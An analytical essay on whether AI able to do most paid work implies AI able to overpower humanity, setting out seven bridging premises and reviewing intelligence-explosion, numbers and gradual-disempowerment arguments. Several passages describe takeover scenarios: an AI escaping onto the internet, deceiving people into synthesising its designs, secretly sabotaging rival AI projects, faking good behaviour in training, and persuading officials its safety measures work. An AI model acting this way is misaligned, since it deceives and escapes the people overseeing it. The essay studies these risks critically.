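# From AI that does most paid work to AI that could overpower humanity: the premises in between

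## Two claims about powerful AI and the premises that connect them

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) tend to rest on one of two claims. The economic claim is that AI systems will become able to do most of the work that people now do for pay. The strategic claim is that AI systems will become able to overpower or outmanoeuvre humanity. AI companies and people who forecast growth mostly discuss the first, while philosophers and researchers who study catastrophic risk mostly discuss the second. The strategic claim follows from the economic one only if several further premises are added. Some writers who hold both claims move quickly between them, since a machine that could do nearly any job sounds as if it could do nearly anything. But people who agree about the economic claim disagree about many of the further premises.

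### The economic claim

AI with very large economic effects is usually called transformative AI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Karnofsky thought this left a great deal to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition that an AI system can meet in any of three ways. It could do, unaided, all the work that human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could itself be the driving technology, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be. Or it could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs in the world or more than half of all wages. The economic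 claim concerns this last kind of system, and "transformative AI" below means AI able to do most paid work.

Other definitions set different thresholds. Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. OpenAI's Charter, which Euronews (2026) dates to 2018, defines a related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Euronews also reports that the company's newer statement of principles puts less emphasis on AGI. Elsewhere OpenAI has used the phrase "generally smarter than humans", which describes a system's intelligence without specifying what work it does. A report for Open Philanthropy on the speed of AI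 progress uses a stricter threshold, AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks.

None of these is precise. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found it unclear what counts as economically useful work and what an advance would have to do to match the industrial revolution. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019), Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered the foundation's definition misunderstood it.

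The definitions also differ in how much of the strategic claim they include. "Highly autonomous" in OpenAI's wording and "unaided" in Karnofsky's both imply some ability to work without supervision. Karnofsky's automated scientist comes close to assuming that AI can do AI research. Someone who accepts that "AGI is coming" may therefore have accepted one or two of the connecting premises without noticing, depending on which definition they had in mind.

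### The strategic claim

The standard term is "decisive strategic advantage", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) quotes its definition as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination".

This is a demanding standard. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the advantage depends on the holder's surroundings, so a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. It adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the holder may need to be safe from every existing and future attack. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), from Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book, one commenter suggested that the United States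 could have dominated the world by using its first few atomic bombs on Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941–42, and would have survived losing a few cities too.

Karnofsky later stated the strategic claim more bluntly in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He wrote that the kind of AI he expected could defeat the combined forces of the world. By defeat he meant that people "could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", and he explicitly excluded milder outcomes such as subtle manipulation. He thought AIs with roughly human abilities could do this if there were enough of them.

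*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) defines a lower bar, a "major strategic advantage", which is large enough to threaten a global catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. An AI that killed a large part of humanity and was destroyed in the attempt would have had a major advantage but not a decisive one. The strategic claim is about a decisive advantage. "Strategically decisive AI" here means AI that could overpower or outmanoeuvre the rest of humanity if someone, or something, directed it to.

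### Why the first claim does not entail the second

Suppose a company sells a system that keeps accounts, answers customers, drafts contracts, reads medical scans and writes routine business software. With cheap robots attached, it also drives lorries and stocks warehouses. It does all this unaided and for no more than people would charge. If it can do enough occupations like these to account for more than half of world wages, it is transformative AI.

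Yet such a system may be unable to find better ways to build AI, in which case human researchers would still develop its successors at the old pace. Two rivals may sell something just as good within a year. The system may work only on the jobs its customers give it and have no goals that last beyond them. And the company keeps its data centres in a country whose courts, police and army do not take orders from it. The economy would change enormously, but the system could not improve itself, keep a lead over its rivals, pursue goals of its own or command armed force. Neither it nor its owner would be close to world domination.

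Karnofsky thought such a case unlikely because an AI broad enough to do most jobs would probably far surpass people in some domains, and so would probably also qualify as an automated scientist or as a transformative technology of surveillance or war. This is plausible, but it is one sentence of opinion, and whether it is right depends on which domains those are. The example would still hold if the AI were superhuman only at bookkeeping, but not if it were superhuman at AI research.

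Some people accept something close to the economic claim but reject the strategic one. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) calls their view the "replacement doctrine". Some of its adherents expect machines to replace nearly all human labour, leaving people in the economy only as consumers and owners of capital, yet expect that no actor will gain the means to prevail over all the others. They may be wrong, but these two beliefs don't contradict each other.

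AI might also become able to overpower humanity without first doing most paid work. Kokotajlo argues that an AI takeover might happen before economic growth speeds up at all, which would make growth a poor warning sign. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, concedes that existential threats do not strictly depend on mass automation, since an AI useful only for biotechnology or cyberattacks could do great harm. It still argues that automation adds to the danger, because AI systems that already fill crucial roles in the economy have a better chance of mobilising the resources needed to disempower people. Transformative AI therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for strategically decisive AI, but it could make some of the intermediate steps a good deal easier.

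### Seven bridging premises

A bridging premise is a claim needed to get from "AI can do most paid work" to "AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage". Seven such premises recur.

1. The automated work includes frontier AI research, the work of making the most capable AI systems more capable, as distinct from using or adapting them. Very few people do this work, so AI could take over most paid employment and leave it out.

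2. Automated research accelerates. Each improvement in AI has to bring the next one sooner, with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. If good ideas become harder to find fast enough, automation gives progress a single push and the pace then settles or falls.

3. A lead grows instead of fading. The opposing force is diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first holders to rivals and the wider economy. In his article for Forethought, Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country in AI could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop others copying its technology.

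4. The systems are long-horizon agents, meaning that they pursue a goal over many steps and a long time with little human direction. A great deal of paid work comes in short pieces that somebody checks, and a system could do all of it without being an agent of this kind.

5. Copies act together. A million copies of one system have the strength of a million workers only if they pull in the same direction. Karnofsky's argument from numbers starts by supposing that they do.

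6. Digital skill reaches the physical world. An AI without a body has to work through robots, through machines it controls over a network, or through human proxies, people who act in the physical or legal world on its behalf, knowingly or not.

7. Economic resources become political and military power. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who took part in Grace's reading group, doubted this for companies. He thought an economically dominant firm much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with seizing everyone else's.

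Different arguments need different premises from the list, as Sotala's short scenarios show. In his classic takeover, an AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers, improves itself explosively, escapes onto the internet, gathers resources in secret and strikes. This scenario needs automated research, acceleration, a lead that lasts long enough, an agent with long-run aims and a way to act physically. It depends less on cooperation between separate systems, because there is only one. In his gradual takeover, companies, governments and individuals hand over one function after another until they depend on AI for everything. This scenario doesn't require AI to do AI research or anyone to hold a lead, and people willingly give AI the means to act physically. It depends almost entirely on whether AI systems that run an economy thereby hold power that people cannot take back. Sotala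 rates the result as only a major advantage, so showing that it is decisive would need further argument.

This affects how likely the strategic claim is. The forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* distinguishes conjunctive models, in which a disaster needs several conditions together, from disjunctive models, in which any one of several conditions is enough. A disaster is at most as probable as its least probable condition in a conjunctive model, and at least as probable as its most probable condition in a disjunctive one. For illustration, suppose each premise an argument needs has a probability of 0.8, given that the earlier ones hold. An argument that needs all seven premises then succeeds with probability 0.8⁷, or about 0.21, while one that needs only three succeeds with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51. It is therefore a mistake to count every premise against every argument.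 The arguments also share premises, so their probabilities should not be added up as if they were independent. For example, several arguments fail together if digital skill never extends to the physical world.

### Whether AI could take power and whether it would

All of this concerns what AI could do. Whether it would try is a separate question, although discussions often conflate the two. *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, separates them. The usual reason to expect AI systems to seek power is that some subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with a wide variety of final goals. They might obtain power through great skill at the relevant tasks, through sheer numbers, or because people hand it over voluntarily. Someone can find one of these arguments strong and the other weak.

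Karnofsky's 2022 essay is entirely about capability. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that cooperate to overthrow humanity, and then considers whether the systems could succeed. He holds that if they could, people should worry even before anyone has explained why an AI might form such a goal. That is a claim about the burden of proof, and a reader may accept his view of the capability without accepting that claim.

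Capability and motive are not completely separable. Whether a system is a long-horizon agent depends partly on what it is disposed to do. So does whether its copies act together, since copies that could coordinate have little combined power without a common aim. Motive also affects when an AI acts. Sotala points out that an AI that expects a rival AI to move first may act early, even with a low chance of success, because waiting would lower that chance further. The other premises can mostly be assessed before considering motive.

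### Who would hold the advantage

Under Bostrom's definition, the actor could be a state or company that uses AI and keeps control of it, or the AI systems themselves. Amadori and colleagues find that this distinction mainly divides the two more dramatic schools of thought. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" expect the first developer of superintelligent AI to gain overwhelming superiority over everyone else, while those of the "extinction doctrine" expect humanity to lose control of it. The two camps largely agree about how capable the AI would be but disagree about whether its makers could control it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was describing power held by people when he warned in *Our principles* (2026) that a handful of companies controlling superintelligence might come to hold power.

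Which premises matter most depends on whether an organization or the AI systems themselves would hold the power. A government that directs its own AI can set the goals and coordinate the copies itself, so the AI needs no motive of its own, and long-horizon agency and spontaneous cooperation matter much less. The government already has soldiers, factories and a legal system, and mainly needs a lead that rivals cannot close by copying. A company is in a weaker position because it has to turn wealth into force while being watched by a state that already has force. AI systems acting for themselves need nearly all the premises to hold. They must have persistent aims, cooperate, and be able to act in the physical world, or else have people who give them these things.

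Some cases fall between the two. In another of Sotala's scenarios, Google follows the advice of a strategic AI that remains formally confined. The advice steadily strengthens the company, and code written by the AI secretly sabotages competing AI projects, until Google is the dominant power in the world. The company formally holds the advantage, but Sotala classes the AI as "confined but effectively in control", which could happen if its advice had never been wrong and nobody wanted to risk their job by going against it.

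## The view that automated AI research leads to decisive power

The best-known argument that capable AI leads to decisive power depends on automating a single occupation, AI research. In this argument, once AI systems learn to do the work of the people who build AI, research speeds up, because a company can run as many copies of an automated researcher as its computers allow. The resulting systems soon become far more capable than any human and can invent technology, persuade people and plan well enough to prevail over anyone who opposes them.

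### From Good to Bostrom

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the core of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

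Good's definition doesn't specify how large each improvement is or how long it takes. A machine that needed ten years to find a successor one per cent better than itself would fit the definition without causing an intelligence explosion. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, compared self-improvement with a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission causes slightly less than one further fission on average and grows exponentially if it causes slightly more. He suggested that AI might cross a similar threshold with little warning. Yudkowsky also thought that people misjudge the scale of intelligence. The gap between a dull person and Einstein looks enormous to us, but it may be tiny compared with the range of possible minds, so an AI could pass through it quickly. To illustrate how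 such an AI might act physically, he described one that designs molecular machines, emails the DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, and uses payment or deception to get somebody to mix the vials that come back.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* models the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as the "optimisation power" applied to it (roughly, the amount of skilled design effort) divided by its "recalcitrance" (how hard it is to improve). Once the system supplies most of the effort itself, each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next one, so progress speeds up unless recalcitrance rises just as fast.

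Bostrom also tried to explain how intelligence becomes power. He listed six "cognitive superpowers": intelligence amplification, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system has one of these if it is sufficiently better than everyone else at the corresponding tasks. Intelligence amplification matters most, because a system good only at improving AI can use that skill to acquire the other five. An AI might prevail without the economic productivity superpower.

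The argument depends heavily on the word "superpower". A system that outclassed everyone else at strategy, hacking and weapons research together would very likely prevail. People disagree about whether any system would get that far ahead in a world that contains other AI systems, some only slightly weaker.

### Automating one job instead of all of them

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to current technology in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and thought it strikingly plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. A leading company could then run perhaps 100 million automated researchers and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He thought the most important obstacle was limited computing power for experiments, but expected automated researchers to use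 it much more efficiently than people do.

Aschenbrenner was explicit that AI only had to automate AI research first, not everything. People do that research on computers, so automating it does not require better robots. His main concern was the balance of power between states. In the Gulf War of 1991, a coalition whose technology was perhaps two or three decades ahead defeated a large Iraqi army with few losses of its own. He argued that if AI compressed decades of military research into a few years, a lead of months in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

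In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect the AI itself to gain the advantage. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. They don't think anyone can predict how the AI would win, just as an amateur playing a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can safely predict the result.

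Both sides in chess start with the same pieces, and the same program would lose if it started with only a king and two pawns. An AI would start with almost nothing, while people hold the factories and armies. Yudkowsky and Soares respond mainly with a story in which an AI escapes from its developer and gathers money, computers and human helpers before it becomes vastly more intelligent. The story describes one way an AI might acquire the resources it lacks, but how likely any such way is to succeed is a matter of judgement.

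### Why a small economic footprint gives no reassurance

If the decisive system only needs to have automated AI research, it could exist while most people still have their old jobs. Kokotajlo develops this point in his essay on GDP. He argues that what matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would cause both the point of no return and faster economic growth, but the two may require different capabilities and may follow those capabilities after different delays. Anyone who expects them to come together has to show that the capabilities are closely related and that the delays are similar.

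He gives several reasons why growth might come later. New capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI has to be cheaper than a worker to replace one, but a system that costs a million dollars a day could still be worth running to direct a political faction from behind the scenes. Speeding up the world economy means designing products, building factories and displacing established firms, which may take years, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI off the market. And an AI may not need to conquer anything at first. If it can persuade officials that its safety measures work and that the critics are paranoid, its position will improve with time.

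Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet growth in world output did not speed up until around 1850.

Kokotajlo makes the same complaint about measuring the speed of "takeoff", the transition to very powerful AI. Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. Kokotajlo imagines an AI that costs $10,000 per hour of subjective thought but is clever enough to neutralise its opponents, so the point of no return passes quickly. Because the AI is so expensive, the economy then grows only gradually, and Christiano's definition classes the takeoff as slow. Kokotajlo would prefer to judge speed by conditions before the point of no return, such as whether smaller failures give warning and whether many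 projects have comparable AI.

Kokotajlo says these arguments are not conclusive, and the LessWrong version of the essay is labeled "Strong opinion, lightly held". The arguments show that power and growth could come in either order, but not that an early takeover is likely. The colonial precedent is also mixed. The conquests before 1700 took about two centuries, and European powers gained the upper hand over China and most of the African interior only in the nineteenth century, when industrial growth was under way.

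### AI 2027

Kokotajlo later led the team that wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which focuses on building AI that speeds up AI research. The scenario and its supplement on takeoff give each milestone a date and a multiplier. A multiplier of 5 means the company makes as much progress on AI software in one month as it would in five without AI's help.

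| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistance | Helps human researchers | End of 2026 | 1.9 |
| Superhuman coder | Does the coding of the company's best engineers, faster and more cheaply | March 2027 | about 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does all the intellectual work of the best AI researchers, faster and more cheaply | August 2027 | about 25 |
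| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is far better at AI research than any human | November 2027 | about 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Is far better than the best humans at every intellectual task | Around the turn of 2028 | about 2,000 |

*AI 2027* gets its dates by estimating how long people would need for each step without AI (roughly a century for the last one) and then applying the multipliers. Both sets of numbers rest largely on judgement. In the podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), co-author Eli Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that so much detail makes any particular story less likely to come true.

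OpenBrain earns about $55 billion a year at the end of 2026, roughly a twentieth of one per cent of world output, so the explosion starts while AI is still a small part of the economy. Automating the wider economy is therefore not needed to gain the lead, but it may be needed to use it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by co-author Scott Alexander, explains that a misaligned AI would move against people only once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. In the scenario's worse ending, the AI first gets governments to let it build factories and robots.

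*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, found that quantitative progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace and that most qualitative predictions were on track. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was 74.5% in mid-2025, compared with 85% in the scenario. The speed-up of research was also behind, mainly because the project had come to think it had overestimated the speed-up at the start. At 65% of the scenario's pace, and allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, takeoff would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The review also found that the leading American companies were at most about two months apart, while the scenario had OpenBrain three to nine months ahead.

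Since the scenario appeared, the team's forecasts have moved later and then earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous models had. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), moved the forecasts sharply earlier. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this would put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. METR's figure covers AI progress as a whole, so it is not directly comparable with the multipliers in the table. Lifland and colleagues all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone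 deliberately slows development. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), agreed with the direction of the change but still put the probability of that outcome somewhat below 50%.

The forecast moved by years within twelve months and depends heavily on one uncertain estimate about one company, so it should not inspire much confidence in any particular date. The update also concerns only how soon research speeds up, and METR's estimate is not evidence of whether the resulting systems could overpower anyone.

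### The September 2026 paper

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful recent statement of the view. Its twenty-two authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. The last three signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

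They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They concentrate on software because a company can put an improved system back to work on research almost at once, while new chips take years of manufacturing and construction. They estimate the size of an automated workforce from the roughly 10¹³ tokens (the word fragments that language models process) that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day. Models use about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day, so this output would equal the work of about 20 million researchers. The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of ten in either direction, and it assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

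They become less confident as the argument proceeds. They say that AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. They say "preliminary evidence" suggests that an explosive acceleration is possible. Limited data indicate that diminishing returns would not prevent it, but the evidence on whether a shortage of computing power would is mixed. They have only indirect evidence about tasks that resist automation and no direct evidence about slow processes such as long training runs. They add that productivity gains so far have not reached the level that would set off an explosion.

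Chan and colleagues argue that existing checks on power work only while no actor can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others". A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and rivals who foresaw this might attack first. People with secret access to the best systems might use them to persuade key decision-makers. As AI takes over the functions of the state, a seizure of power would need the cooperation of fewer people. They support these claims with reasoning and references to other work, but offer no quantitative analysis comparable to their treatment of acceleration.

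They also describe how things could go differently. AI may become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it does so in general, which would give society time to respond. Even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, since experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation all take time. The spread of AI to rivals could preserve the checks on power, and better defences could make the world more stable. They conclude that the possibility is serious enough to prepare for urgently, which is a much weaker claim than Aschenbrenner or Yudkowsky and Soares make.

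### What the view depends on

The view requires premise 1, that the automated work includes frontier AI research, but it requires hardly any other automation. It also requires premise 2, that automated research keeps accelerating, at least long enough to carry AI well past the human level. If a burst of progress soon levelled off, the leader might gain little more than a better product.

Acceleration only partly supports premise 3, that a lead grows. If a company is two months ahead and its research runs at ten times today's pace, its lead equals twenty months of progress at today's rate. But its rival reaches the same point two months later and speeds up as well. The leader has to do something in those two months that the rival cannot undo, or stop the rival from following. If companies are as close together as the AI Futures Project found them to be in early 2026, the leader would have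 very little time for either.

The view also depends on the claim that much greater intelligence brings much greater power, which is not one of the seven premises. *Superintelligence* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* both rely on this claim instead of establishing premises 6 and 7 separately, on the grounds that a sufficiently intelligent system would find its own way to get machines, money and allies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, supports part of the claim by predicting that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of technological development into years or months. But if most of the delay in developing weapons and industry comes from building and testing things, extra intelligence would shorten it much less, and a system could be far more intelligent than its opponents for some time without being able to defeat them.

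## The view that human-level AI is enough, by numbers or by gradual handover

Two other arguments do not depend on AI becoming more intelligent than people, so they could hold even without an intelligence explosion. One is that AI systems with roughly human abilities could become numerous enough to defeat humanity if they worked together. The other is that humanity could lose control without any attack, if people hand work and decisions over to AI because doing so benefits them and eventually find that they cannot take them back.

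### How many copies could run

Karnofsky made the argument from numbers in his 2022 essay on Cold Takes. He imagined a system that could do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just finished training already has the hardware to run a great many copies.

Karnofsky took his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computation human-level AI might need, using comparisons with biology. He assumed that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP (a FLOP is one basic arithmetic operation) and that one running copy uses 10¹⁴ FLOP every second. The rest is a division:

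10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is enough to run about 317 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky put the world's working-age population at about 5 billion, so the copies would equal about 6% of it, which is where his range of 5 to 10% comes from. They would outnumber the active and reserve members of the American armed forces by more than a hundred to one.

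The number of copies depends only on the ratio of the compute used for training to the compute needed to run each copy. If a copy needed ten times as much compute to run, which is roughly Cotra's central estimate, and training needed no more, there would be only about 32 million copies, or 0.6% of the working-age population. Karnofsky chose inputs that fit an early arrival, around 2036. He says that Cotra's central assumptions would give a higher total, which can only be true if they raise training compute by a larger factor than running compute.

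The calculation gives years of running time, so the number of copies that can run at once depends on how long training took. Hardware that finished training in a year could run 317 million copies at once, while hardware that finished in three months must be four times as fast and could run about 1.3 billion. A copy that works day and night puts in more than four times the hours of a full-time employee, so a headcount may understate the labour available. But the calculation counts only arithmetic, and memory or data movement may limit how many copies a machine can run. Karnofsky also treats the AI as a single system from a single training run, and acknowledges that Cotra meant her report to set bounds, not to predict this literally.

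More recent figures are lower. Chan and colleagues estimate 20 million automated researchers, about a sixteenth of Karnofsky's total, although the top of their range is not far below his. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that roughly 30,000 agents ran at once on its most-used internal platform, about one ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's total.

Karnofsky's number is an estimate of capacity, meaning how many copies the hardware could run if the developer used it for nothing else. Anthropic's is a count of actual use on one platform inside one company, so it leaves out customers and depends on how much work the staff had to hand over. The two also count different units. Karnofsky's copy can do whatever a skilled remote worker can do, for a year, while an agent is a running instance of a model with a task, which may be short and may need a person to check the result. A count of 30,000 agents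 therefore doesn't show that Karnofsky's estimate is too high. Even a count of 300 million wouldn't show that he was right about what the copies could do.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine agents carried out an AI safety research project over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 per agent-hour. At this price, 317 million agents running round the clock would cost about $62 trillion a year, more than half of world output. This estimate may be too high, because the $18,000 may include computing for the agents' experiments, and Karnofsky's developer would already own its hardware. Even so, computing would have to become far cheaper or far more plentiful before anyone could keep that many agents working.

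### From a large population to a victory

The first generation of copies would probably not be enough, since the United States has roughly 300 million people and could not defeat the rest of the world combined. Karnofsky calls it a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. He thinks they could reach billions and build a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. This assumes that hundreds of millions of additional software engineers and traders would all find profitable work despite competing with one another.

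One objection is that people could still switch off the servers. Karnofsky answers that the AIs would find human allies and property where they would be safe from shutdown. Another objection is that many companies and governments would have AI, so no single one could prevail. He replies that this balance would not protect people if the AIs on every side preferred to cooperate with each other against them. The outcome would then depend only on the combined strength of all AIs compared with that of all humans.

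That reply works only because he assumed at the start that the AIs would cooperate. He remarks in a footnote that they could coordinate by opening email accounts and writing to each other. But they would also need a shared aim and some reason to trust that the others would join in, which are harder to establish than a way to exchange messages. Without a shared aim and that trust, many of the copies would help defend people against the rest.

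Karnofsky also considers a world that deliberately runs very few human-level AIs. He thinks this could be more dangerous in some ways, because an AI that broke into enough servers could copy itself with little competition for the hardware. The copies would all descend from one system, which makes it more plausible that they would share an aim. But this version of the argument relies much more on a single AI's skill at hacking and on nobody noticing while it multiplies.

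### Christiano's slow failure

Large numbers of AIs could matter even if they never attack. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then, he said, people would have no other way to get the work done. Almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI, and the AIs would not want people to reverse the change and could stop anyone who tried.

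Christiano had described how this might come about in a 2019 post, *What failure looks like*. He thought the catastrophe would probably not be one AI surprising its makers and quickly gaining a decisive advantage. He began with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Trial and error can show which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice much more easily than it can show whether electing her would help create the society Bob wants. It is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their real control over resources. Machine learning widens the gap because it can search a huge number of strategies for whatever improves the measurement.

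Companies, police forces and legislatures would then get better at producing good figures. A police force might reduce complaints by suppressing them and by hiding its own failures. For a while people would notice such things and choose better measures. But as the system became more complicated, correcting it would become a job for AI, which would again pursue something measurable. Any country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Since people really would be getting richer for a time, they might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

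Christiano adds a more violent possibility, which depends on the AI systems' goals. A system that seeks influence has good reason to do well in training, so training may favour such systems and fail to remove them. He didn't know how often this would happen, but he found it very plausible that it would happen by default. The systems would make themselves useful for as long as that benefited them. A war or a serious cyberattack might then cause some automated services to fail, and other systems might gain more by keeping control through the collapse than by continuing to serve. They would not need to coordinate beforehand, because the same shock would change all their incentives at once. He also describes a bloodless version, in which military leaders give an order and find that it has no effect.

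### Why institutions respond to people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains in more detail why institutions might stop serving people even if no AI seeks power. It argues that people keep economies, states and cultures roughly in line with their wishes partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, strikes and boycotts, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. In the United States, payments for labour make up about 60% of output and consumer spending about 70%, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

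Governments depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the growth of public education and political rights to that dependence. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its security services, and those people can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state without this dependence to a "rentier state", which lives on oil or similar revenue instead of taxes and tends to be less answerable to its citizens.

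If AI supplies the labour, this pressure weakens. A company that keeps people in charge of investment and purchasing loses business to one that lets a faster AI decide. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues similarly that a government that removed AI from its armed forces would be outmatched once other militaries rely on it. Strikes lose their force, and households that lived on wages have less to spend. A government that taxes the profits of AI has less reason to educate its citizens or bargain with them. Automated police and armies contain nobody who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections may continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

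Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one institution to correct another can move the problem instead of solving it. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on a government that no longer depends on them. The companies can also spend their growing wealth on shifting policy and public opinion in favour of more automation.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. People who are relatively disempowered may be richer than anyone today, but have little say in what the economy produces or its direction. Disempowerment is absolute when people struggle to get food, energy or land because AI-run activity outbids them. The step from relative to absolute disempowerment is less well supported than the rest of the argument. It requires the price of necessities to rise faster than people's incomes, and governments to let that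 happen even though the harm would be obvious.

The argument also becomes stronger as automation becomes more complete. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) also expect competition to force firms and individuals to give up decisions to AI, and they expect this to be irreversible because AI's abilities would grow much faster than people's. But they define transformative AI as able to do every economically valuable task better than people. AI that does only most paid work leaves some jobs to humans, and those jobs may give the people who hold them a lot of leverage. For example, a government whose soldiers and power-station engineers are still human has to keep them reasonably content.

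### Ownership, delegation and resistance

The main reply is that the owners of capital would keep their influence, even though most people might lose theirs. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that the most convincing versions of the gradual handover story either rely on misaligned AI, whose aims differ from what people intended, or end with a few people holding power instead of nobody. People who can no longer earn wages may still own companies and other capital. If AIs are not paid, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs are paid, competition between easily copied workers may push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left over.

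Davidson makes the same point about politics. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. If they had truthful AI advisers, they would learn that they were about to lose power and would have strong reason to agree on how to prevent it. He thinks it is coherent that everyone could lose power despite well-aligned AI, but guesses this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

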